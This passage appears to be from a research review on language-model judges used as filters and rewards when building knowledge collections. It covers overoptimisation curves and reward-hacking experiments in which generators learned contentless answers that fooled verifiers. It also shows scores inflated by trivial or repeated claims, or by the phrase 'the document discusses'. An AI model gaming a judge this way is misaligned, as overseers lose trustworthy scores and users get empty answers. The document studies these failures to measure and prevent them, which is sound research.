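| GPT-2 | 0.514 → 0.615 | 2.31 → 2.64 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.571 → 0.619 | 2.86 → 3.14 |
| Alpaca, no examples | 0.509 → 0.603 | 2.98 → 3.36 |
| Alpaca, with examples | 0.552 → 0.608 | 3.19 → 3.38 |
| Alpaca, briefly trained on the task | 0.563 → 0.611 | 3.02 → 3.36 |

Ratings rose for every generator, and again on a second set of harder prompts. The scorer's random errors on single sentences largely cancel out over the many thousands of sentences used to train the second model. Repeated selection can favour the scorer's systematic errors until they dominate the output, but the selection here was apparently too weak for that.

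Gains in the score poorly predicted gains in human ratings. GPT-2's score rose twice as much as the briefly trained Alpaca's, but their human ratings rose by about the same amount. The scorer also gave one rival method for GPT-2 a score of 0.469, below that of the unsteered model, although people rated the method's sentences slightly higher than the unsteered model's.

### Filters in 2025 and 2026

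Many recent pipelines filter outputs with a general language model that is given written criteria, instead of training a judge on human verdicts. Any human labels are used to check the model's verdicts.

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, built test items from facts in two databases, such as the fact that a certain species is a flea and therefore an insect. An OpenAI model kept an item only if it judged the facts to be grammatical, unambiguous, well known and true. It kept between 46 and 73 per cent of the 2,000 items in each of five sets. Two people then checked 50 unfiltered items per set, and each approved at least 88 per cent of those the model had accepted. But the model also rejected many good items. In the set with the flea example, both people approved 39 of the 50 items, while the model accepted 22 of the 50 and rejected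 at least 19 of those 39.

A check in *RARE* (2026), which describes a way to build test questions for document search, shows the same pattern. Eight researchers reviewed items from two filtering steps. The language model had passed half of these items and rejected the other half.

| Filtering step | Passed items that people also passed | Rejected items that people would have passed |
|---|---|---|
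| Information | 112 of 120 | 51 of 120 |
| Questions | 108 of 120 | 59 of 120 |

*RARE* defends this strictness by arguing that a flawed question harms a benchmark more than losing a valid one does. The argument holds if the lost questions resemble those that remain. If the filter mainly rejects unusual or difficult questions, the benchmark becomes easier as well as cleaner.

Even a strict threshold can let many errors through. In *DKL* (2026), a Llama 3.1 model rated question-answer pairs from 1 to 10, and the filter kept only those rated 10. This removed about 71 per cent of the pairs that people had identified as badly formed, a false positive rate of about 29 per cent. A closely related model, Llama 3.3, later graded answers to the remaining questions. *DKL* compared these grades with human labels only on filtered examples, where the two may agree more often than on the full set.

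A generator can also filter its own output. In *Noise or Nuance*, Clay, Jiménez-Ruiz and Madhyastha (2025) had Qwen3 8B, a small open model, complete factual tuples and then rate each completion three times from 0 to 100. Keeping only completions with an average rating of at least 50 raised precision from 0.10 to 0.44, while the share of correct answers found barely changed, from 0.310 to 0.305. The paper calculated both measures by comparing the completions with known answers. The filter removed many errors, but on average more than half of the answers it kept were still wrong.

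Trained judges are still used as filters. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes a language model built to evaluate other models' output. Its developers filtered four of their largest training datasets with an existing reward model, a judge trained to score answers, and the effect varied between datasets. *Counterfactual Samples Constructing and Training for Commonsense Statements Estimation* uses a trained plausibility judge to remove false statements from GPT-3's output before another model uses the rest to answer questions.

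Some large collections are built without such a filter. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) used GPT-5.1 to write 38.4 million tuples for about $7,000. Their pipeline elicits facts, finds the names in them and works out which names refer to the same thing, so that the city of Munich isn't confused with the film *Munich*. It doesn't test whether the facts are true.

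## How selection and training find a judge's mistakes

A judge used as a filter discards some of what a generator has already written. Its verdicts can also decide which version of a generator researchers keep, which of many outputs a user receives, and how a generator changes during training. Optimisation pressure, the influence of the judge's approval on what the generator produces, increases roughly in that order. As it increases, rarer mistakes by the judge can come to dominate the output.

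### Generators that never meet the judge

COMET was under no such pressure, because its training never involved the judge. Its adversarial outputs were mistakes it would have made with any judge, and this judge happened to accept them. If a generator makes few such mistakes, they can't raise its score by much. By the workers' votes, 8.31 per cent of COMET's tuples were false, so even a classifier that accepted them all would have added only 8.31 points to the score. Under pressure, the share of false outputs can grow, so that limit no longer holds.

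### Choosing a version by its score

Researchers apply mild selection pressure when they train several versions of a generator and keep the one with the highest judge score. Some of the winner's lead is luck. If ten equally good versions each write 1,200 tuples and the judge accepts 95 per cent on average, the best of the ten will score about one percentage point above that average. Scoring the winner again on new prompts removes this part of its lead. The rest may come from habits that the judge wrongly rewards, which the winner will repeat on the new prompts too.

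The classifier's accepted tuples gave little basis for choosing between the two best versions of COMET, which differed by only one. Bosselut and colleagues instead used examples to show the benefit of writing relations as ordinary words. Asked what a dove symbolises, the version with ordinary words wrote "purity", while the version with relation symbols wrote "submarine".

In automatic prompt revision, a program repeatedly rewrites the generator's instructions and keeps each change that raises the judge's score, so the change affects every later output. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a defect-finding system in which one such change raised the share of explanations that a judge passed from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The new instructions used the vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same.

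A version's score is an average over many outputs, so choosing between versions by score favours faults that affect many outputs, such as a style of wording. A mistake that occurs once in 1,000 outputs barely changes the average.

### Picking the best of many outputs

Rare mistakes matter much more in best-of-n sampling, where the generator writes n outputs for the same prompt and a program returns the one with the highest judge score. Suppose that 0.5 per cent of outputs get the judge's top score without deserving it. The chance that a batch of n contains at least one of them is

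1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ

which is 4.9 per cent for a batch of 10, 39 per cent for 100 and 99 per cent for 1,000.

Whether a faulty output is selected depends on the scores of the other outputs in its batch. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives a formula for the chance that the selected output is correct. For each score level, the formula multiplies the chance that the batch's highest score falls on that level by the share of outputs at that level that are correct, then adds the results. As the batch size n grows, accuracy approaches the share of correct outputs at the top level.

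The table below applies the formula to two invented judges. Both give a middle score to 30 per cent of outputs, and 90 per cent of those are correct. The first judge gives its top score to only 0.5 per cent of outputs, all incorrect. The second gives its top score to the same 0.5 per cent and to another 4.5 per cent, all correct. Both judges give the remaining outputs a low score, and 10 per cent of those are correct.

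| Outputs per batch | Batches with an undeserved top score (%) | Accuracy with first judge (%) | Accuracy with second judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 34 | 38 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 83 | 89 |
| 100 | 39 | 55 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 0.6 | 90 |

With the first judge, the winner's average score keeps rising as n increases, but accuracy peaks at about 84 per cent with 12 outputs and then collapses. With the second judge, accuracy levels off at 90 per cent because nine in ten outputs at the top level are correct.

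*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) reports a decline of the first kind with a six-billion-parameter learned judge. Accuracy improved as the number of solutions per problem rose to 400, then began to fall as the number increased further. The paper suggests that a longer search eventually turns up "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier".

A judge that only accepts or rejects has no top level to exploit. If a program returns a random accepted output, its accuracy on a given prompt is

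(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

where s is the acceptance rate and a is the share of outputs that are both correct and accepted. In the earlier example of a judge with a true positive rate of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 30 per cent, accuracy climbs towards 0.54 / 0.66, the same 82 per cent that filtering gave, however many outputs the generator writes.

That ceiling is much lower for hard prompts. If the generator is right only 1 per cent of the time, a is 0.009 and s is 0.306, so 3 per cent of accepted outputs are correct. An acceptance that comes only after many rejections is therefore suspect, as *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows for mathematical problems. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) finds the same pattern in programs checked by a set of tests. A few attempts solve the easy tasks, and the hard ones that remain are more likely to yield a program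 that passes the tests but has a hidden fault. *NOVA* (2026) points out a similar problem for knowledge collections as they grow. When few new true statements are left to find, even a small false positive rate can fill the additions with false ones.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, and found that a third of them each fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote over nine calls to randomly chosen judges accepted 53.4 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 50.7 per cent for a single call. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same vote accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single call.

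### The overoptimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first study to measure in detail how true quality changes as a generator is optimised harder against a judge. The judges were reward models, which learn from pairs of answers to give the preferred answer a higher score. Because human ratings would have cost too much, a reward model with six billion parameters replaced human raters, and its score counted as true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from these labels. The researchers then optimised a generator against one smaller judge at a time.

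They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the generator's output probabilities have moved from where they started. For best-of-n sampling it is

KL = log n − (n − 1) / n

or 1.4 for 10 outputs, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. With d as the square root of KL, the change in true quality closely followed

- d × (α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- d × (α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, which trains the generator with the judge's score as its reward.

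The constant α reflects how much the judge helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the harm from its mistakes grows. In the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at d = α / 2β and returns to its starting level at d = α / β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality would peak at about 150 outputs per prompt and return to its starting level at about 24 million.

The small judge's score kept rising after true quality had begun to fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs with up to 1,000 outputs per prompt, and it still fit when they tested it on up to 60,000. Larger judges, and judges trained on more data, led to higher true quality. A larger generator gained less from the optimisation, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

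Gao and colleagues discuss two main ways a high score can mislead. The first is noise. If a judge's score is true quality plus random error of the same variance, an output that scores two points above average is on average only one point better. Selection then raises true quality, but by less than it raises the score. The second can lower true quality. A judge may learn from its training data that longer answers are usually better, and optimisation may then produce answers so long that the rule no longer holds. Gao and colleagues think this second mechanism causes most of the decline.

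Their "true quality" was a large model's score. If that model shared a mistake with the small judges, outputs that exploited the mistake would have counted as improvements, so real quality could have begun to decline earlier than their curves show.

### Later work on the curve

The curve also appears in methods that train a generator directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also described these methods' results well. The study used GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality.

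Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that under best-of-n sampling, true quality can rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. Under their assumptions, it changes direction at most once. A judge whose only error is to score every output ten points too high does no harm, because it still ranks the outputs correctly.

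Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of the judge's training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of labelled pairs and K the permitted KL, the largest possible gain in true quality grows roughly as

√ min(log M, K)

Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation can't add true quality and may reduce it. Increasing the number of pairs from 1,000 to a million doubles log M, from 6.9 to 13.8, but raises the largest possible gain by only 41 per cent. In experiments with up to 300,000 pairs, the formula accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in results. As in the 2022 study, a large model supplied both the labels and the measure of quality.

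KL divergence, which here measures how far a generator has moved from its original version, is a poor guide to whether reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling is riskier. Gao and colleagues warned that reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar effect. Wahi adds that a small change to a generator can do great damage if the judge makes mistakes on text close to what the generator already writes, while a large change can be harmless if the judge stays accurate on the new output.

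A judge that does better on a fixed test set isn't necessarily better for training a generator. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), judges that write out their reasoning before giving a score do better on validation data than judges that don't, but this advantage shrinks, and often reverses, once a generator trains against them.

### A more accurate judge that training exploited

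Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) traced such a reversal in detail in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter generator on mathematics problems with known answers. The generator wrote eight answers to each problem, and reinforcement learning made the rewarded answers more likely.

The judge, or verifier, only had to decide whether an answer matched the reference answer. Hand-written rules almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject many correct ones written in an unexpected format, such as 45° instead of π/4. Huang and colleagues therefore had a small language model recheck every answer that the rules rejected. They fine-tuned this model on about 20,000 examples in which its verdict matched that of GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model.

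On a fixed test of answers that the rules had not accepted, fine-tuning raised the judge's precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its true positive rate from 0.49 to 0.62. But after about 450 steps of training the generator, the reward from the fine-tuned judge rose sharply. GPT-4o separately graded answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint, and its grades did not rise with the reward. They fell steeply towards the end of training, as did accuracy on the benchmarks. The generator had largely stopped solving problems and was producing empty or meaningless answers that the judge marked as correct.

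GPT-4o is also a learned judge. Two people who checked 1,000 of its verdicts agreed with it almost perfectly, but those verdicts were on ordinary answers, not the contentless ones that appeared later. The drop in benchmark accuracy is separate evidence that the generator had become worse.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second set of mathematics problems and a set of general science questions. The next table shows the benchmark accuracy of the resulting generators. It includes a fine-tuned judge from another research group, which the generator did not exploit.

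| Source of the reward | First mathematics set (%) | Second mathematics set (%) | Science set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules and the other group's judge | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules and the newly fine-tuned judge | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The mathematics figures come from each run's best checkpoint, so they understate the damage at the end of training. The generator scored 36.4 per cent on the science benchmark before this training, slightly more than after training with the exploited judge.

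Fine-tuning made the judge better at assessing ordinary answers but in several respects worse at rejecting contentless ones, which the accuracy test did not include. Huang and colleagues later tested the judge on 13 kinds of contentless or manipulative answer and reported their main results for six. Fine-tuning raised the judge's acceptance of five of these, in one case from 21.7 to 35.0 per cent, and roughly halved its acceptance of the sixth.

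Yet the original judge had also accepted more than a fifth of several kinds of answers, and the generator never exploited it. With the original judge, the generator reached 57.3 per cent on the first mathematics set, better than with any judge in the table. A high false positive rate was evidently not enough to make the generator exploit a judge. Huang and colleagues suspect that their generator was too weak to find the original judge's mistakes.

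A judge that gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning was the most robust. For each of the six kinds of contentless answer, it accepted at most about 1 per cent, and during training the reward it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

### Exposure

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) offers an explanation for the difference between the two judges. Training can reinforce a faulty pattern only if the generator produces it and the judge accepts it. The paper defines a pattern's exposure as the rate at which the generator produces it multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts it. Multiplying exposure by the number of answers per training step gives the expected number of rewarded answers with that pattern in each step.

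In one of their runs, the generator produced one contentless pattern in 2.13 per cent of its answers before training, and the judge accepted that pattern on 61 per cent of problems. It produced a second pattern in 0.59 per cent of its answers, and the judge accepted this one on 90 per cent of problems. With 256 answers per step, the expected numbers of rewarded answers are

- first pattern: 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3
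- second pattern: 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 = 1.4

Someone who tested only the judge would have worried about the second pattern, but Lyu and colleagues predicted before training that the generator would exploit the first pattern. They expected this to happen at around step 82, and probably between steps 44 and 153. It happened at step 60.

In their main experiment, Lyu and colleagues used a generator with 1.5 billion parameters, seven judges and 14 known patterns of contentless answer. The generator almost never produced these patterns by itself, so the researchers added them to its fine-tuning data, where each made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 per cent of the examples. They rotated these percentages across three versions of the data so that each pattern appeared once at each level and its frequency did not depend on how readily the judges accepted it.

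Before training began, they estimated how often the generator produced each pattern by sampling 4,000 answers for each starting generator and set of problems. They also measured each judge's false positive rate by trying the patterns on 471 problems. Of the 36 main runs, each 300 steps long, 24 paired four judges with easy and hard problems, nine tested the other three judges on hard problems, and three were controls without added patterns. A pattern counted as exploited when the share of the generator's output that used the pattern and was wrong but accepted rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

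The generator exploited a pattern in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure, which is the product of a pattern's false positive rate and its production rate. That pattern had the highest false positive rate in only 6 runs and the highest production rate in only 2. In 5 runs, neither rate was the highest.

Exposure's advantage over false positive rate looks smaller when the comparison includes every pattern in a run, not just the first one exploited. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, the chance that an exploited pattern ranked above an unexploited one was 97.4 per cent by exposure and 93.7 per cent by false positive rate. Many patterns have a false positive rate near zero, so either measure can rule them out. Lyu and colleagues also ranked patterns by the judges' accuracy on ordinary answers, treating less accurate judges as riskier, but this gave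 37.9 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

The seven judges included the original and fine-tuned judges from Huang and colleagues' study. On ordinary answers, the fine-tuned judge was again more accurate, at 97.9 per cent compared with 93.3 per cent for the original. But it accepted two of the contentless patterns on 63 and 61 per cent of problems, compared with 13 and 37 per cent for the original. On hard problems, the generator exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. Each pair of runs started from the same generator, so the difference came from the judges.

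Exposure also helped predict when exploitation would begin. The first exploited patterns each appeared in 234 to 804 rewarded answers before their use rose sharply. A pattern rewarded twice as often should reach that point in about half as many steps, and this was roughly the case. No pattern that started with fewer than 1.92 expected rewards per step reached it within the 300 steps.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

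All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original generator had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. The training method, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the other answers to the same problem. In a group of eight, if q is the share of answers that the judge accepts, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

which determines how strongly training reinforces it. If the judge accepts one answer in eight, that answer's advantage is 2.47. If it accepts six, each has an advantage of 0.54. Early in training, the judges that proved vulnerable accepted about a fifth of answers to hard problems and almost two-thirds of answers to easy ones, so an accepted contentless answer had about 2.6 times the advantage on a hard problem.

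Rejected answers have a negative advantage, so training reinforces a pattern on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the generator's other answers. Training would reinforce a pattern with a false positive rate of 50 per cent if the judge accepts a fifth of all answers, but discourage it if the judge accepts two-thirds. This may be why some patterns on easy problems never spread even though their expected rewards reached 9.4 per step. Likewise, if the judge accepts 66 per cent of a generator's tuples on average, the generator would learn to avoid false statements that the judge accepts 30 per cent of the time and to write more of any kind that it accepts 90 per cent of the time.

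The easy and hard problems also came from different mixtures of sources, which may explain part of the contrast. Lyu and colleagues found the same gap in advantage within a single source, but they did not train generators on one source alone.

### Later patterns and blocked patterns

Exposure measured at the start predicts only which pattern spreads first. Once that pattern fills most of a group, its false positive rate becomes the average that other patterns have to beat. A pattern that the judge accepts more often can then take over, provided the generator still produces it. In six of the runs, including some follow-up experiments, a second pattern spread after the first, and each time the second had the higher false positive rate.

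Blocking one pattern may just lead the generator to exploit another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected a single pattern. In two, the rule blocked the pattern that the generator had exploited first, and another pattern began to spread rapidly only 10 and 20 steps later than the first had. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false positive rate, and the generator exploited the same pattern as before. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs, while false positive rate alone did so in none.

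### How far the exposure results reach

These experiments cover one small generator, problems with whole-number answers, and 14 known patterns. An ordinary wrong answer that a judge accepted did not count as exploitation, so the results don't show whether exposure predicts the spread of plausible mistakes, which are the main concern for generated knowledge.

The added patterns also made exploitation much more likely. In the main runs, they replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Six further runs used only two patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8 per cent of the examples, and exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in all six. But the three controls without added patterns showed no exploitation. Before fine-tuning, the generator had produced the patterns in 19 of 174,760 answers, or about once in 36 training steps.

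Huang and colleagues' generator found contentless answers without any such help. It was larger, trained for longer, and used 8,192 answers per training step instead of 256. If it produced these patterns at the same natural rate, about one would have appeared in every step. Larger batches may therefore give rare patterns more chances, although each answer then has less influence on the generator.

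## Scores raised by trivial, repeated or irrelevant claims

In the training experiments, generators earned rewards for wrong or empty answers because the judge wrongly accepted them. A score can also rise when the judge makes no mistake. If the score is the share of a text's claims that are true, a generator can raise it by adding true claims that are useless to the reader.

### Judges that look up evidence

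The ConceptNet classifier could rely only on what it had learned in training. An evidence-based judge instead compares each claim with a source, such as an encyclopedia article. FActScore, a method from 2023 for checking biographies written by language models, is the model for most of these judges. It has three steps:

1. A language model splits the text into short claims, each with a single piece of information.
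2. For each claim, a program retrieves passages from Wikipedia, and a language model decides whether they support the claim.
3. The program divides the number of supported claims, S, by the total number of claims, T.

The result, S / T, is the text's factual precision.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, describe two successors from 2024, SAFE and VeriScore, that also work outside biographies. SAFE rewrites vague references so that each claim makes sense alone, drops claims that are irrelevant to the question, and checks the rest against search results. VeriScore's developers objected that this relevance check also removes many claims worth verifying. VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could settle, but it credits supported claims whether or not they are relevant.

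These judges count a claim as unsupported if the search finds nothing to back it, even when the claim is true, so scores depend heavily on the source searched. When Amatya and colleagues checked one model's biographies, average precision was 35 per cent against web search results and 14 per cent against each person's Wikipedia article.

### How accurate GPTKB is

Researchers use the same kind of judge on GPTKB, a series of knowledge bases drawn entirely from language models. A program asks a model to state what it knows about one subject as tuples, picks out the names among the objects, and then asks about each one. The first run started with the engineer Vannevar Bush and produced 101 million tuples from GPT-4o-mini in 27 hours for $3,500, according to *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025). The latest large version, GPTKB 2.0, consists of 38.4 million tuples that Hu and colleagues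 obtained from GPT-5.1.

The next table combines results for that version with those in *GPTKB v1.5* (2025), which describes a collection of 100 million tuples from GPT-4.1.

| Version | Judge | Tuples checked | True (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1.5 | Automatic, with web search | 1,000 | 75.5 |
| v1.5 | Human | 100 | 75 |
| 2.0 | Automatic, with web search and a description of the subject | 1,000 | 92.8 |
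| 2.0 | Automatic, with web search only | 1,000 | 80.0 |
| 2.0 | Human | 200 | 94.5 |

The 80.0 per cent figure comes from *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), a second paper on the same collection. A language model wrote the one-sentence description when it added the subject to the knowledge base. The description can tell the judge whether a tuple about Munich concerns the city or the film, so some of the gain from 80.0 to 92.8 is probably legitimate. But Hu and colleagues warn that text from a language model could bias the judge, and the two figures don't show how much each effect contributes. Since v1.5 identified its subjects by name alone, 80.0 is probably the fairer figure to compare with its 75.5.

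The human figure is uncertain too. A second person labelled 100 of the 200 tuples, marked 90 per cent of those as true, and disagreed with the first person on ten tuples.

*GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) presents a tool that lets anyone build such a knowledge base on a chosen topic, and stresses that its tuples may be wrong. In one collection, GPT-6 Luna placed the two wings of San Francisco's Transamerica Pyramid near the skyscraper's base instead of at its top.

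A model can also have high precision while knowing, or at least saying, very little. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked 20 models for everything they knew about 500 subjects with Wikipedia articles. They then used a smaller model to compare the models' tuples with those articles and with other web pages. They measured precision and also recall, the share of facts in the sources that followed from a model's tuples. GPT-5 Nano had the highest precision, 92.8 per cent, but a recall of only 8.9 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest recall, 34.9 per cent, and a precision of 64.0 per cent. On F1, which combines the two measures, Gemini 3 Flash ranked first and GPT-5 Nano eighteenth.

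The judge in that study accepted 91.5 per cent of tuples taken from Wikipedia, but only 2.2 per cent of tuples whose object had been replaced with one from another subject's tuple with the same relation. Such swaps are easier to catch than a generator's own mistakes. People agreed with 80 per cent of the 200 verdicts they checked.

### A higher score with every accepted claim true

Suppose a biography makes ten claims and the evidence supports six, for a precision of 60 per cent. The generator then adds ten claims that nobody would dispute, for example that the subject was a person and was once a child. Precision rises to 80 per cent because the evidence now supports 16 of 20 claims, but the four unsupported claims remain and the reader has learned nothing new.

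Adding k true claims changes precision from S / T to

(S + k) / (T + k)

which approaches 100 per cent as k grows. In this example, 30 trivial claims would bring the score to 90 per cent.

The judge accepts the added claims because they are true, so none of them is an adversarial output. A better judge would accept fewer false claims but would still accept the trivial ones, so the remedy has to change which claims count towards the score.

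*Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) reproduces parts of two entries from the first GPTKB that show the difference between false claims and true ones of little value. Most of the tuples about the cartoonist Jorge Cham are correct, but his spouse is invented, and a judge that accepted that tuple would be wrong. The tuples about Vienna all appear to be correct, which makes Vienna the better entry by precision alone, but a large share of them only list things the city is famous for, from Sigmund Freud to a coffee festival.

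Knowledge bases can also store one fact several times. Earlier versions of GPTKB treated every name as a separate subject, so "Allianz", "Allianz SE" and "Allianz Group" could each receive the same tuples about one insurance company. When Giordano, Hu and Razniewski built a small knowledge base about Babylon, their tool merged an average of 1,195 names into 662 subjects. Precision does not reflect this merging, because each copy of a true tuple counts as true.

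### Counting only unique and informative claims

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, tested how much trivial and repeated claims could raise a score. They wrote a few example biographies for each kind of claim, had the language model Mistral 7B produce more in the same style, and trained both Mistral and the much weaker GPT-2 to imitate them. They then scored new biographies with FActScore, with and without their own filter, also called CORE.

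| Biographies | FActScore (%) | FActScore with CORE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral, trivial claims | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Mistral, repeated claims | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, trivial claims | 82.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-2, repeated claims | 35.4 | 5.4 |

Without the filter, GPT-2 scored 28 points above ordinary Mistral by making trivial claims. Repetition raised its score much less, perhaps because a model has to produce a true claim about a person before repeating it can raise the score.

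SAFE was no more resistant to trivial claims than FActScore, despite its relevance check, because even the claim that someone is a person is relevant to a biography. Its score for Mistral rose from 61.7 per cent for ordinary biographies to 84.8 per cent for trivial ones. On medical questions, the score barely changed, from 83.4 to 83.6 per cent, because Mistral's ordinary answers already scored well.

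CORE works between the splitting of a text into claims and the checking of those claims. It first gives each claim a weight for informativeness:

weight = −log P(claim | statements true of anyone)

For biographies, the statements true of anyone include "X is a person" and "X breathes". A separate model estimates how probable each claim is given only these statements. A claim with a probability of 0.99 gets a weight of 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.02 gets 3.9. CORE then selects the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim follows from another, and it excludes any claim that follows directly from the statements true of anyone. From a text about the astronaut Michael Collins, it would keep the claim that he was the command module pilot of Apollo 11 in 1969 and drop the claim that he was a pilot. FActScore or SAFE then checks only the remaining claims.

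CORE should remove all ten trivial claims from the padded biography. If none of the original ten follows from another, precision returns to 60 per cent.

Jiang and colleagues also tried to hide false claims behind padding. They took ordinary biographies, made about half of the supported claims false, and appended trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the altered biographies scored higher than the originals on FActScore, but they never did on CORE.

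These tests used texts the researchers designed to be trivial or repetitive, and no one checked by hand whether CORE kept the right claims in ordinary writing. An informative claim can also be irrelevant. A surprising fact about the wrong person would get a high weight, so Jiang and colleagues added a separate yes-or-no test of whether the sentence each claim came from is relevant.

### Phrases with no factual content

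Padding that contains no claim can also raise a score, but then the fault is in the judge. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, studied judges that score how well a summary agrees with its source document. They found that the word pairs "the document" and "document discusses" were unusually common in high-scoring summaries, and combined them into the phrase "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document.

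They first submitted each of these in place of a summary. Four judges, all of which used trained models, scored these on average more than 0.2 higher than the real summary, on a scale from 0 to 1. Appending the text to a real summary raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the summary's factual errors did. In an example chosen for its large effect, the judge MiniCheck gave 0.005 to the claim that water has a "structural memory" and 0.49 to the same claim followed by "The document discusses".

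A fifth judge, GPT-4o-mini with written instructions, was hardly affected, but it sometimes relied on what it already knew instead of on the source. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it documents altered to contain false statements, each with two summaries, one that matched the document and one that was true but contradicted it. The judge preferred the summary that contradicted the document in about 3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.2 per cent when the documents were accurate.

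### Five methods that train for factual precision

If a score rewards padding, a generator trained to maximize it may learn to pad. Amatya and colleagues looked for this in five published methods that train language models to be more factual. They first tried to reproduce each method in its original set-up.

| Method | What the training favours | Result of the reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Answers with high factual precision | More factual, as published, but less helpful than published |
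| FactAlign | Answers and sentences that do well under SAFE | Published model improved on its starting point; retrained model got worse |
| KnowRL | Correct short answers, or declining to answer | Published model's score rose, but it declined most questions |
| FactGRPO | Mainly a high value of S / (1 + T) | Slightly higher precision, far below the published gain |
| FAITH | Correct short answers, or declining when the model lacks the knowledge | Small average gain, and the model almost never declined |

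No method reproduced in full. The KnowRL result shows how a score can improve while the model answers fewer questions correctly. Its reward is 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining, so declining has the higher expected reward unless the model has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. On 500 factual questions, accuracy among the questions answered rose from 2.0 per cent before training to 5.7 per cent in the published model. The trained model declined 93 per cent of the questions and got two right, whereas the original had got nine right.

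Some of the reproductions were much smaller than the original experiments. FactGRPO ran for 400 steps, about 11 per cent of the published number, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. FAITH's reinforcement learning used 10,000 of its 93,904 training prompts, and the researchers had to omit its retrieval stage. FactAlign was retrained without a general dataset that the original used.

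To compare the five methods fairly, Amatya and colleagues then applied them all to the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, and scored the results with VeriScore. They tested on biographies and a set of general requests for factual information. A language model also labelled each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the request, which gave a second, stricter precision score.

| Model | Supported claims per biography | Biographies: precision, all claims (%) | Biographies: precision, relevance required (%) | Requests: precision, all claims (%) | Requests: precision, relevance required (%) |
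|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.0 | 35.1 | 28.3 | 61.8 | 49.1 |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 33.8 | 29.4 | 62.1 | 50.0 |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 34.3 | 28.4 | 59.8 | 48.4 |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 28.1 | 23.7 | 58.2 | 47.1 |
| FactGRPO | 10.1 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 62.4 | 47.1 |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 10.1 | 9.7 |

Overall, no method did significantly better than the untrained model. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, but its answers were about three words long. On general requests, most of its answers contained no claim and so scored zero precision. Leaving those answers out would raise its precision from 10 to 78 per cent.

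FactGRPO made the only other significant gain, on a score that combines precision with recall and gives full recall to any biography with at least 20 supported claims. After the relevance check, it beat the untrained model by 1.7 points, but the gain was no longer significant when the researchers raised the requirement from 20 claims to 23. On short questions about common misconceptions, FactGRPO's accuracy was 23 per cent and FAITH's was 17 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for the untrained model.

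The relevance check lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general requests, except for FAITH's very short answers. Before the check, FactGRPO had the highest precision on general requests. Afterwards it was two points below the untrained model, but neither difference was significant.

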